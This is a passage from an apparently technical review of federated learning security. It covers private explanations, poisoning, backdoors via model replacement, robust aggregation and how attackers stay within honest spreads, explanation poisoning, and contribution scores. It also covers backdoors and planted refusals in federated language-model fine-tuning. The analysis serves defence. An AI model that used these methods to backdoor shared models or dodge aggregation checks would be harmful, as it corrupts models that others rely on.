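The calculation assumes that someone trustworthy adds the noise to the average. If the phones don't trust the server, each could add noise of 10.77 to every coordinate before sending its vector, but the average would then have noise of 0.34 instead of 0.011. Secure aggregation avoids most of this loss. Since the server sees only the total, each phone can add about 1/32 as much noise, and these shares combine into the right amount. Colluding phones can subtract their own shares, so the honest ones have to add slightly more. In TU Berlin's comparison of the same options for updates, noise alone leaves the server with a noisy copy of each client's update, while noise with secure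 aggregation leaves it with only a noisy total.

### Explanations of a differentially private model

Clients can make the model itself differentially private by clipping their contributions during training and adding noise. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, point out what this means for explanations. Let $M$ train the model and let $g$ turn the model into an explanation without going back to the training records. For any set $S$ of explanations, let $T$ be the set of models that $g$ turns into a member of $S$. Then

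$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[g(M(D')) \in S] + \delta$$

If a model is trained with differential privacy, any explanation computed from it without using the training records again has the same privacy guarantee. This property is called post-processing. A curious client can therefore compute as many explanations as it likes without learning more about the training records than the guarantee allows. The guarantee must cover every model the client has seen, including those from intermediate rounds.

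The main drawback of private training is a worse model. Patel and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary network was 83.6% accurate, and private versions with $\varepsilon$ of 10, 2 and 0.5 reached 81%, 74% and 52%. For a similar model of facial expressions with $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the explanation scattered importance almost at random across the face. This may accurately reflect a model that had learned almost nothing, but the private models were also harder to approximate, so the explanations fitted the most private model less well.

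Post-processing does not protect the query record, because the guarantee covers only the training data. Anyone who knows a linear model and its baseline can still work back from the attributions to the record, as in the earlier example. Noise could protect the record directly, but a single explanation covers only one record, so the noise cannot be averaged out across clients or patients. With $n = 1$, the formula above requires noise of 10.77 per coordinate on a vector of length at most 1, which would make the explanation meaningless. Oksuz and colleagues list formal protection for the explained record among the field's open problems.

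Post-processing also doesn't protect private reference records, because an explainer that uses them draws on more than the model. The smoking model adds 3 points for each pack a day. Hospital B explains a two-pack smoker's score using nine reference patients who average 1.5 packs, so smoking's attribution is 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5. B then adds a tenth reference patient, and the same smoker's attribution falls to 0.75. Anyone who knows the model and the number of reference patients can work out that the average rose from 1.5 to 1.75 packs, which means the new patient smokes 10 × 1.75 − 9 × 1.5 = 4 packs a day.

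Patel and colleagues protect the reference records separately. They explain a prediction by fitting a linear model to the reference records near the query record, and add Gaussian noise at every step of the fitting. They also limit the weight of each record, which makes the noise needed inversely proportional to the number of records. With about 8.8 million film reviews and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per explanation, the five words their method ranked as most influential included on average 3.9 of the five that LIME picked. Few hospitals have that many reference records. One with 10,000 patients would need nearly 900 times as much noise at each step for the same $\varepsilon$ and number of steps.

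Each of these explanations uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. To use less of it, Patel and colleagues reuse an earlier explanation if the new record is close to an old one, and otherwise start the fitting from the most suitable earlier explanation. In tests with runs of 1,500 queries, the first hundred or so accounted for most of the budget used. Once the budget is gone, the system can fit new explanations to the ones it has already released. These are less accurate, but they use no more of the budget because they only post-process released results.

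### Altering the explanation before release

A service can also change what it releases without changing the model. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) aimed to remove clues about training-set membership from 15 explanation methods. The researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of German traffic signs. They measured how many training images an attacker could identify from explanations alone while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images.

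Where a method had adjustable settings, they searched for ones that leaked less. For methods without such settings, such as saliency maps, they capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. Leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. On traffic signs, the attacker's success fell from 46.4% to zero when the explanation was the input multiplied by its gradient, but only from 43.5% to 15.9% for Integrated Gradients.

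Ben Hmida and colleagues define utility as stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. The 3.3% therefore does not measure lost faithfulness. A blank heatmap would be perfectly stable but would give no information about the model. They considered a measure of faithfulness but rejected it because its scale varied too much between methods.

The initial leakage is also uncertain. When the attacker practised on members and non-members from the same distribution, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of CIFAR-10 members across the seven methods tested. The higher figures came from an attacker that practised on non-members from a different distribution. If the non-members in the final test also differed from the members, some of the measured leakage may reflect that difference rather than membership.

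The researchers compared their changes with differentially private training, which gave lower leakage for some methods but reduced the classifiers' performance by 2.5% to 10%. For Anchors, which explains a prediction by finding the parts of an image that are enough to determine it, private training seemed to increase leakage, with the attacker's success on CIFAR-100 rising from 43% to 62%. This is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, because at the $\varepsilon$ of 10 used there, an attacker that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members may in theory identify almost every member.

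The changes in *DeepLeak* have no formal guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker that does not adapt. An adaptive attacker can, for example, request the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which reduces independent noise to a tenth. A service can prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it every time. A client that has the model doesn't need to average answers, because it can compute the original explanation itself.

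In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) tested noisy explanations in a federation. They divided 8,000 card transactions among three simulated banks, each of which trained a set of decision trees. The server combined the trees into one model, and a version of the Shapley method for trees produced a vector of 40 feature attributions for each transaction. The attacker practised on some of these vectors, knowing which came from training transactions, then guessed whether 1,200 others did.

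In one protected version, the researchers clipped each vector to length 0.8 and added noise. In the other, they clipped the output values stored in the trees and added noise to them. Both versions had a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1.2.

| Version | Fraud detection (1 is perfect, about 0.5 is guessing) | Membership accuracy | Top ten features kept | Rank correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
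| One central model | 0.901 | 61.67% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Plain federation | 0.899 | 51.58% | 100% | 0.980 |
| Federation, noisy explanations | 0.899 | 49.75% | 80% | 0.793 |
| Federation, noisy trees | 0.504 | 49.92% | 70% | 0.762 |

Adding noise to the trees ruined the model, but adding it to the explanations left fraud detection unchanged. The evidence that the noise improved privacy is much weaker. With 1,200 guesses, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points, so 51.58% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and plain federation may not have had a leak for the noise to remove.

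Most of the drop in membership accuracy came from the move to federation, which Gul and Homayounvala attribute to averaging. But they deliberately tuned the central model to overfit and gave the banks' models different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of federation. They also report only one run with noise, and they used only three banks with similar data and an attacker that did not adapt to the noise.

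The noise is also too small for the stated guarantee. The paper uses Laplace noise, whose required size depends on the *sum* of the absolute changes in all 40 scores. Two vectors of length 0.8 can differ by up to 10.1 by this measure. If the noise scale was 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, as the paper's description implies, the true $\varepsilon$ for one explanation is about 15 instead of 1.2.

Even this noise would swamp a single explanation, because its standard deviation of 0.94 per score is larger than the length of the whole clipped vector. So the 80% overlap probably describes a ranking averaged over many transactions. An auditor could use such a ranking to see what the model generally relies on, but it wouldn't explain to a customer why the bank blocked a payment.

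### Four ways to release less

Clients can also choose where to compute explanations and how much detail to share.

| Approach | What it protects | What remains exposed | Faithfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the explanation on the client | Query record and private reference data, from everyone else | Training records, through the shared model | None, but others cannot check it |
| Release only aggregates | Individual query records, and whole clients with enough noise | What the group has in common | All detail about individual cases |
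| Coarsen the explanation | Exact feature values | Approximate values and many yes-or-no facts | Exact scores, and differences within groups of features |
| Compute it under encryption | The inputs, from whoever does the computing | Whatever the recipient can infer from the result | None for simple models, some for networks |

In horizontal federation, keeping explanations on the client is usually easiest, since each client has the model and its own records. A doctor gets the full explanation of a patient's score, and no other participant sees it. The hospital still has to protect stored reports, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend limiting who can read them, encrypting them and deleting them after a set time. A vertical federation cannot rely on this approach, because no client has all the features or the whole model.

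Aggregates suit questions about the model as a whole, but they can mislead. If a drug raises the predicted risk by 2 points for half the patients and lowers it by 2 for the rest, its average attribution is zero, as if the model ignored it. Averaging the sizes of the attributions gives 2, which shows that the drug matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. The clients could publish both averages, but would have to divide the privacy budget between the two averages.

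Coarsening can mean rounding scores, grouping features or reporting only the most important ones. In the smoking model with a baseline of half a pack, an exact attribution of 4.5 reveals that the patient smokes two packs a day. If the hospital reports only that the score is between 3 and 6, the recipient learns that the patient smokes between 1.5 and 2.5 packs a day, and the patient can still see that smoking was the main reason for the result. But coarsening barely protects a yes-or-no feature such as sex, because the sign of its score may be enough to reveal it. For images, Ben Hmida and colleagues found that using fewer, larger segments reduced leakage from SHAP and Anchors but also made the explanations less useful by their measure.

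Encryption can hide the records from the party that computes the explanation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Attributions for a linear model need only these operations, so a server can compute them from an encrypted record and return a result that only the client can decrypt. Neural networks also use operations such as ReLU, which common schemes replace with approximations that can change the attributions slightly. The computation can also take a long time. An exact Shapley calculation for 40 features has to consider about a trillion subsets, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

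Encryption is mainly useful in vertical federation, where the parties could use a protocol such as Jetchev and Vuille's. But if the bank in the earlier example decrypted a separate attribution for each of the fintech company's features, it could still work out those features.

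## What can a malicious participant do to the shared model?

Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy checks whether a client computed its update honestly. A malicious server can corrupt the shared model by sending out any model it likes, while a malicious client can do so only through the updates it submits.

### Ways to poison a model

A malicious client can use data poisoning, where it falsifies its records and then trains as instructed, or model poisoning, where it changes the update it sends. Model poisoning gives the client more control because it can send any numbers, whereas falsified records can only lead to updates that training could produce. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on a next-word predictor with about 80,000 simulated clients. With model poisoning, 8 malicious clients were enough to make the model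 suggest the attacker's word half the time, while data poisoning required at least 400.

However, data poisoning needs much less access than changing an update, because anyone can mislabel the photographs on their own phone without breaking into the training software. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes data poisoning as far more practical for this reason.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs, for example by making the model miss one type of tumour. A backdoor causes errors only when a trigger is present. Some triggers are artificial, such as a pattern of pixels that the attacker has to add to each image. Others occur naturally. One of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors made a model classify green cars as birds, and another completed "pasta from Astoria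 is" with "delicious". The model behaves normally on everything else, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. (A client can also try to corrupt the model's explanations and leave its predictions alone.)

### How one client can replace the model

Suppose 100 clients with equal numbers of records are training a model, and one of its weights is 1.0. Training has nearly converged, so the 99 honest clients send back a value very close to 1.0. The last client is malicious and wants the weight to be 1.5. If it submits 1.5, the average rises only to 1.005. It has to submit the $x$ that solves

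$$\frac{99 \times 1.0 + x}{100} = 1.5$$

which is 51. In general, to move a weight from $w$ to $w^*$ among $n$ equally weighted clients, the attacker submits

$$x = n\,(w^* - w) + w$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The formula applies to every weight, so an attacker can train a complete backdoored model on its own and then substitute it for the shared one. The substitution still works approximately if honest clients change the weights slightly. If their average is 1.02, the new weight is 1.52 instead of 1.5. The approximation works best late in training because, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains, honest clients then submit almost the same model they received.

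In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one malicious client in one round raised a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training the model. It lasted longer if the attacker planted it late, when honest updates mostly cancel each other out, or chose a rare trigger, which honest clients' data seldom contradict.

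### Aggregation rules that resist bad updates

A value of 51 among 99 values near 1.0 is easy to spot. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives such values little or no influence.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each weight and takes the middle one. Only the order matters, so submitting 51 has the same effect as submitting 1.2, and the median stays at about 1.0. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it discards ten at each end, it removes the 51 and 19 honest values, and the remaining 80 average about 1.0.

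Norm bounding limits the size of each update. The server clips larger updates, as in differentially private training, but adds no noise. If the current weight is 1 and an attacker submits 51, the change is 50. With a limit of 0.1, the server reduces that change to 0.1, and the average moves to 1.001. The attacker would need 500 such rounds to reach 1.5, even if the honest clients never pushed the weight back.

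Krum keeps a single update, the one with the closest neighbours. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are bad, it scores each update $g_i$ by its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, $N_i$, and picks the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose five clients submit updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 51, and at most one client is malicious. Krum then scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.05, 1.3 scores 0.13, and 51 scores about 4,960. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Bulyan also selects several updates, but then averages only the values nearest the median for each weight.

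The table shows what each rule does to the 51. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions behind the third column. The last column comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), in which Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, none of them malicious.

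| Rule | New weight | Most bad clients it tolerates among 100 | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | 0 | 86.6% |
| Median | About 1.0 | 49 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | About 1.0 | 49, if it discards that many at each end | 86.6% |
| Limit on update size (0.1) | 1.001 | No proven number | 86.6% |
| Krum | About 1.0 | 48 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | About 1.0 | 48 | 86.2% |
| Bulyan | About 1.0 | 24 | 81.1% |

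These limits apply to the clients in a single round, so an unlucky sample can exceed them even if few clients in the whole federation are bad. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one bad client, and Bulyan needs seven, so neither could protect a federation of three hospitals if one were bad. Most of these rules also need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Poison within the normal spread

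Tolerating 49 bad clients means they cannot move the result arbitrarily far, but they can still bias it. Suppose 80 honest clients propose changes to a weight, and these changes are spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.14, with a mean of +0.02. Another 20 clients collude and all propose −0.10, which is within the honest range. The plain average of all 100 is −0.004, so the weight moves slightly in the wrong direction.

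The robust rules do worse. A trimmed mean that discards 20 values at each end removes all the malicious ones, but it also removes the 20 highest honest ones. The remaining 60 average −0.01, and the median is also −0.01. Both results are within 0.03 of the honest mean, as a robust rule should ensure, but they have the opposite sign. Most robust rules limit the distance from the honest average but do not guarantee the right direction, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack based on this gap. The gap matters most near convergence, when the honest average is small compared with the differences between clients. A bias that is harmless in one round can also add up over hundreds.

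Krum has another weakness in models with many weights. Suppose the honest updates all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, roughly at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two is then 1 + 1 = 2. A client that submits almost the current model, with a change close to zero, is at a squared distance of only 1 from each of them. It therefore scores better than any honest client, and Krum makes its model the next shared model. The attacker doesn't need to scale up its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of malicious clients could get their model selected this way with high probability.

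More elaborate detectors have the same problem. An attacker that knows what the server measures can train its update to look normal on that measure, though this makes the backdoor slightly weaker.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Such attacks are harder to catch when data are non-IID, because honest updates then differ more from one another. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, note that this variation both helps poisoning and weakens robust aggregation. A server that tightens its aggregation rule to catch more attackers will also exclude more honest clients.

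Suppose ten of 100 hospitals treat a rare disease, and their data push one weight up by 0.5, while the other 90 hospitals have no reason to change it. Averaging the updates moves the weight by 0.05, but taking the median, or a trimmed mean that discards ten values at each end, doesn't move it at all. With either of these methods, the model never learns about the disease. From the updates alone, a server cannot distinguish ten hospitals with unusual patients from ten that are colluding.

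Defensive aggregation rules can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor reached 19.3% accuracy with averaging and 16.2% with a median-based rule. In the table above, Krum lowered accuracy by almost 40 percentage points because it kept only one client's update per round.

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks and found almost none that were robust on non-IID data. On handwritten digits with one gradient step per round, median aggregation kept average accuracy across the model-poisoning attacks at 91.9% with IID data but only 52.3% with non-IID data. With FLTrust, the best defence, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small, clean dataset, so it doesn't rely on the clients agreeing with one another. But the server's dataset has to represent every client,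 and a federation may have formed because nobody had such data.

### How dangerous is poisoning in practice?

Much early research assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of clients, or argued that a single malicious client could wreck a model trained by plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that nobody could do either to a large production system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes in the training software, and could make money more easily by using the same access to steal passwords.

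They then tested untargeted attacks at these shares against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On shopping records, model poisoning did more harm, lowering accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With a robust rule, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Limiting update size worked as well as the rules that require more computation. It takes much less computation than Krum, which would have to compare 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 phones.

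The case for plain averaging is weaker than the case for limiting update size. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute plain averaging's robustness to the server rarely picking a malicious client. In their CIFAR-10 test, the server picked 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients were malicious, it would pick one only two or three times. But at the same percentage, a production system that picks 5,000 phones per round would include at least one malicious phone in about 39% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, which assumes the operator would notice any later damage and restore the best version.

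They consider model poisoning impractical in federations of institutions because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. This is a judgement about incentives and security that no experiment tested. If one of three hospitals turned malicious, or an intruder took over its systems, the attacker would control a third of the federation.

*XFED* (2026) agrees that large groups of colluding attackers are unrealistic, but argues that malicious clients can do serious damage without coordinating. It also cites recent attacks that use fake clients, so the attacker would not need to break into real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that production systems keep fake clients out. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends partly on how well the operator checks that each client is a genuine device.

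Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results don't cover backdoors. They acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, and they cite an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues in which one malicious client made a model trained by plain averaging misclassify a chosen input every time. Shejwalkar and colleagues' simple defence, limiting the size of updates, may not help much against backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, succeeded 76.7% of the time against plain averaging, 75.6% against a limit on update size and 18.8% against FLTrust. Every client took part in every round, so these results apply better to a federation of hospitals than to one of phones.

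Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, measured backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections, and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server used plain averaging and picked ten clients at random in each round, whereas many earlier experiments had guaranteed the attackers a place in every round. Under random selection, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round.

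Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training instead of reporting only the final round. Attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions now varied widely. On hospital-stay records, one of the six attacks was consistently effective, while three others were much less successful. On shopping records, another attack succeeded at one particular proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

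Their conclusion that earlier work exaggerated the risk depends partly on their decision not to let attackers scale up updates, which they argued harms the model's accuracy and exposes the attacker. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results in their tests are unsurprising, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that model replacement did not reduce accuracy. On the other hand, their "practical" share of malicious participants, 1% to 10%, is at least ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic.

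Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning. Nearly all offered plain averaging, and only three listed a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan among their security features. Limiting the size of updates would be a simple way to reduce untargeted damage in a federation of phones. Nobody has shown that a comparably simple measure stops backdoors, and a small federation cannot assume that malicious clients are rare.

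### Poisoning language models during fine-tuning

Newer research covers federations that fine-tune an existing language model, often by instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good answers. Here the attacker can target particular topics instead of a label. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained on refusals until the shared model also refused to discuss a chosen subject. Refusals became more common as the malicious share of clients rose from 1% to 20%. At 20%, the model also became generally less helpful and less safe, partly because fewer clients were contributing good examples.

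Defences designed for smaller models may not work for language models. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that existing defences are often unstable on the large updates of language models and miss subtle malicious behaviour. Many federations reduce the size of updates with LoRA, which trains two small matrices and adds their product to the model's weights. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates a blind spot, because a server may check each matrix separately although only their product changes the model. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

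Clients that follow the protocol can also harm the shared model if their training data is harmful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites experiments by Zhao and others in which poisoned data was spread across honest clients and made up less than 10% of the training data. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences that look for malicious clients failed to catch it. *FedDetox* (2026) considers a case with no attacker, where excluding malicious clients would not help. Clients unknowingly train on hate speech or dangerous instructions from their chat logs or the web, which weakens the model's safety training, and averaging passes the damage on to everyone.

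## Can a malicious participant falsify explanations?

A malicious participant can make up the numbers in any explanation it computes itself. If hospital A sends hospital B the attributions for one of its patients, B cannot check them without the patient's record. A can also mislead B without lying, through its choice of reference patients. In the smoking model, if the reference patients average two packs a day, a patient who smokes two packs a day gets an attribution of 0 for smoking.

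B can avoid this by using its own copy of the model to explain predictions for its own patients. But A helped train that model and may have changed it to make B's explanations wrong. This attack, called explanation poisoning, alters a model's explanations while leaving its predictions largely intact. A client can also manipulate contribution scores, because they depend on the updates it sends.

### Why accuracy does not fix the explanation

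Models that make the same predictions can have very different explanations. Suppose the hospitals add a nicotine test to the smoking model, and the reading is always twice the number of packs. The difference between the reading and twice the packs is then zero for every patient, so adding any multiple $k$ of it changes no prediction:

$$f_k = 3 \cdot \text{packs} + 0.1 \cdot \text{age} + k\,(\text{nicotine} - 2 \cdot \text{packs})$$

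A sixty-year-old who smokes two packs a day scores 12 whatever $k$ is, but the input gradient is $3 - 2k$ for packs and $k$ for nicotine. If $k$ is 0, each pack adds 3 points. If $k$ is 1.5, the gradient for packs is 0, so the number of packs seems not to matter. If $k$ is 2, the gradient is −1, so smoking more seems to lower the risk. Testing on real patients cannot distinguish these models, because they differ only on records that never occur, such as a heavy smoker with no nicotine in the blood.

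Real data rarely follow such an exact rule, but classifiers with the same accuracy can still have different gradients. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each record falls on, so two models can separate the same records equally well with boundaries at different angles, and those angles give the models different gradients.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed how to exploit this freedom. They took three image classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to minimise

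$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the model's heatmaps are from the ones the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. For example, if the attacker wants every heatmap to highlight the edges of the picture, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed pattern that is 1 at the edges and 0 in the middle.

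Another version suppressed the pixels that had originally mattered most. When the researchers targeted Grad-CAM, it met their own threshold for success on at least 96% of 10,000 test images. A third version swapped the explanations of two classes, so that the heatmap for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same picture. This worked on more than 90% of images for one network but almost never for another. Across all versions, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

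These heatmaps would be accurate if the extra training had changed what the models relied on. To check this for one manipulated model, Heo and colleagues damaged parts of each image in order of importance, first according to the original heatmap and then according to the new one. With the original order, the model's scores fell almost exactly as the unmanipulated model's did, so it still relied on the same parts of the image. Damaging parts in the new order lowered the scores less than damaging them at random, so the new heatmaps were false, at least for that model.

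SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was harder to manipulate. Its heatmaps became convincingly wrong only after the model had lost about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy, which is how often the right class is among its top five guesses.

Heo and colleagues had full control of the model, which a malicious server also has. Under plain averaging, a client could in principle use model replacement to install such a model, though it would face the same obstacles as with a backdoor.

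### Poisoning heatmaps with recoloured photographs

A client may not need to tamper with its update at all. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) had malicious clients change only the colours of their own photographs. For each photograph $x$, the client looks for the colour change $\theta$ that alters the Grad-CAM heatmap most without altering the prediction:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\mathrm{CAM}(x),\, \mathrm{CAM}(T_\theta(x))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(T_\theta(x)) = f(x)$$

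$T_\theta$ shifts the hue, strengthens or weakens the red, green and blue channels, and adjusts brightness and contrast. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. The client keeps the correct labels, trains as instructed on the recoloured photographs and sends the resulting update.

The researchers then compared heatmaps from the attacked and unattacked shared models. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

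| Malicious clients | Heatmap similarity, 20 rounds | Heatmap similarity, 50 rounds | Overlap of the brightest areas, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.745 | 0.630 | 66.3% |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.389 | 41.2% |
| 50% | 0.552 | 0.317 | 35.5% |

Robust aggregation only partly reduced the effect. In a separate test, similarity was 0.551 with plain averaging, 0.667 with a trimmed mean and 0.671 with the median. Riya and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to the malicious clients' updates looking normal, because their training is ordinary apart from the colours. They don't state which dataset or what share of malicious clients they used. The baseline may contain a misprint, because it pairs a similarity of 0.551 with an overlap of 41.3%, while the main results pair the same overlap with 0.351, for photographs of fires with half the clients malicious.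 If 0.351 is correct, the defences raised similarity by much more than the reported comparison shows.

A larger problem is the comparison with no malicious clients, where similarity is exactly 1.000 for every image. Two honest training runs would almost never produce identical heatmaps, because the server picks clients at random. The researchers therefore seem to have compared the unattacked model with itself, which would mean they did not measure how much heatmaps differ between honest runs. If two honest runs had a similarity of only 0.7, for example, the attack would explain little of the fall from 1.000 to 0.630.

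Drift should be about the same however many clients are malicious, so it cannot easily explain the further fall from 0.630 to 0.317. That fall is better evidence that the recoloured photographs had an effect, but it doesn't show that the careful choice of colours mattered. One test would be to have the same share of clients train on randomly recoloured photographs, but the paper compares chosen colours with random ones only on individual images.

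The abstract also reports that accuracy stayed above 96% on every dataset, although the unattacked CIFAR-10 model was only 70.2% accurate after 50 rounds. The higher figure is "prediction fidelity", which the paper describes in two ways. The first is the share of predictions that match the unattacked model's. By that definition, the 98.6% reported with half the clients malicious would put the attacked model's accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of 70.2%, so the attack would have preserved accuracy. The second is the share of predictions that stay the same when someone recolours the test images, which does not measure whether they are correct. Under either definition, some reported values are below 96%, and the lowest is 92.1%. The abstract also describes the overlap as falling "by up to 35%", but in the table it falls *to* 35.5%.

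The study's measures compare heatmaps with one another, not with what the model relies on, so they don't establish that the new heatmaps were false. Training on recoloured photographs may have led the model to use the background, in which case a heatmap that highlights the background is accurate. An auditor should then worry about the model, which might fail when backgrounds change. A test like the one Heo and colleagues ran, which damages the highlighted parts and tracks the model's score, could distinguish a false heatmap from an accurate one.

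The smallest share of malicious clients in these tests was 10%, which is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning among phones, but only one hospital in a federation of ten. Riya and colleagues suggest that the server track heatmaps on a few test photographs from round to round. Deciding when to raise an alarm would first require measuring how much those heatmaps drift when every client is honest.

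### How to score a client's contribution

Contribution scores are a more obvious target because money may depend on them. They are meant to solve the problem of free riders, which *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) describes as participants that benefit from the shared model while adding little to it.

The simplest score is leave-one-out. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy of the model trained with the clients in $S$, and $N$ is the set of all clients, client $i$ receives

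$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose hospitals A and B hold copies of the same records, while C's are different. The model starts at 50% accuracy. Training with A, B or both raises this to 60%, training with C alone raises it to 70%, and training with C and either or both of the others raises it to 80%. Leave-one-out gives C 80 − 60 = 20 points. It gives A and B zero, because when one is removed the other still supplies the same records, although removing both would lower accuracy by 10 points.

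A hospital's Shapley value is the average improvement it adds over every order in which the hospitals could join. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each receives 5. C always adds 20. The scores add up to 30, the whole improvement.

Computing these values exactly means training a model for every subset of clients, which is more than a million models for 20 clients. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, avoid the extra training by using the updates that clients send anyway. If $I_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, their federated Shapley value for that round is

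$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{|I_t|} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(I_{1:t-1} + (S \cup \{i\})) - v(I_{1:t-1} + S)\big]$$

Here $I_{1:t-1} + S$ is the shared model after the previous round, updated only with the contributions of the clients in $S$. A client scores zero in any round it misses, and its final score is the sum of its scores over all rounds.

If the example above is the first round, A, B and C begin with 5, 5 and 20 points. Suppose the server picks only A and C for the second round. From 80%, A's update alone would raise accuracy to 82%, C's alone to 84%, and both together to 88%. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 3, and C receives 5. The totals are 8, 5 and 25, which again add up to the whole improvement of 38. B ends with fewer points than A, although their data are identical, because the server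 didn't pick B for the second round.

Contribution scores can be unreliable even when nobody cheats. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave five clients increasingly noisy labels, from entirely correct to entirely random. They scaled the scores to add up to 1, so an average client would get 0.200. A fast approximation of the Shapley value gave the clean client 0.203 and the client with random labels 0.189, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A score based on how closely each update's direction matched the combined update separated them more clearly, at 0.215 and 0.173. But when the server combined updates with Krum instead of averaging them, this direction-based score was higher for the random client, at 0.212 against 0.188 for the clean one.

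### How one client can raise its score

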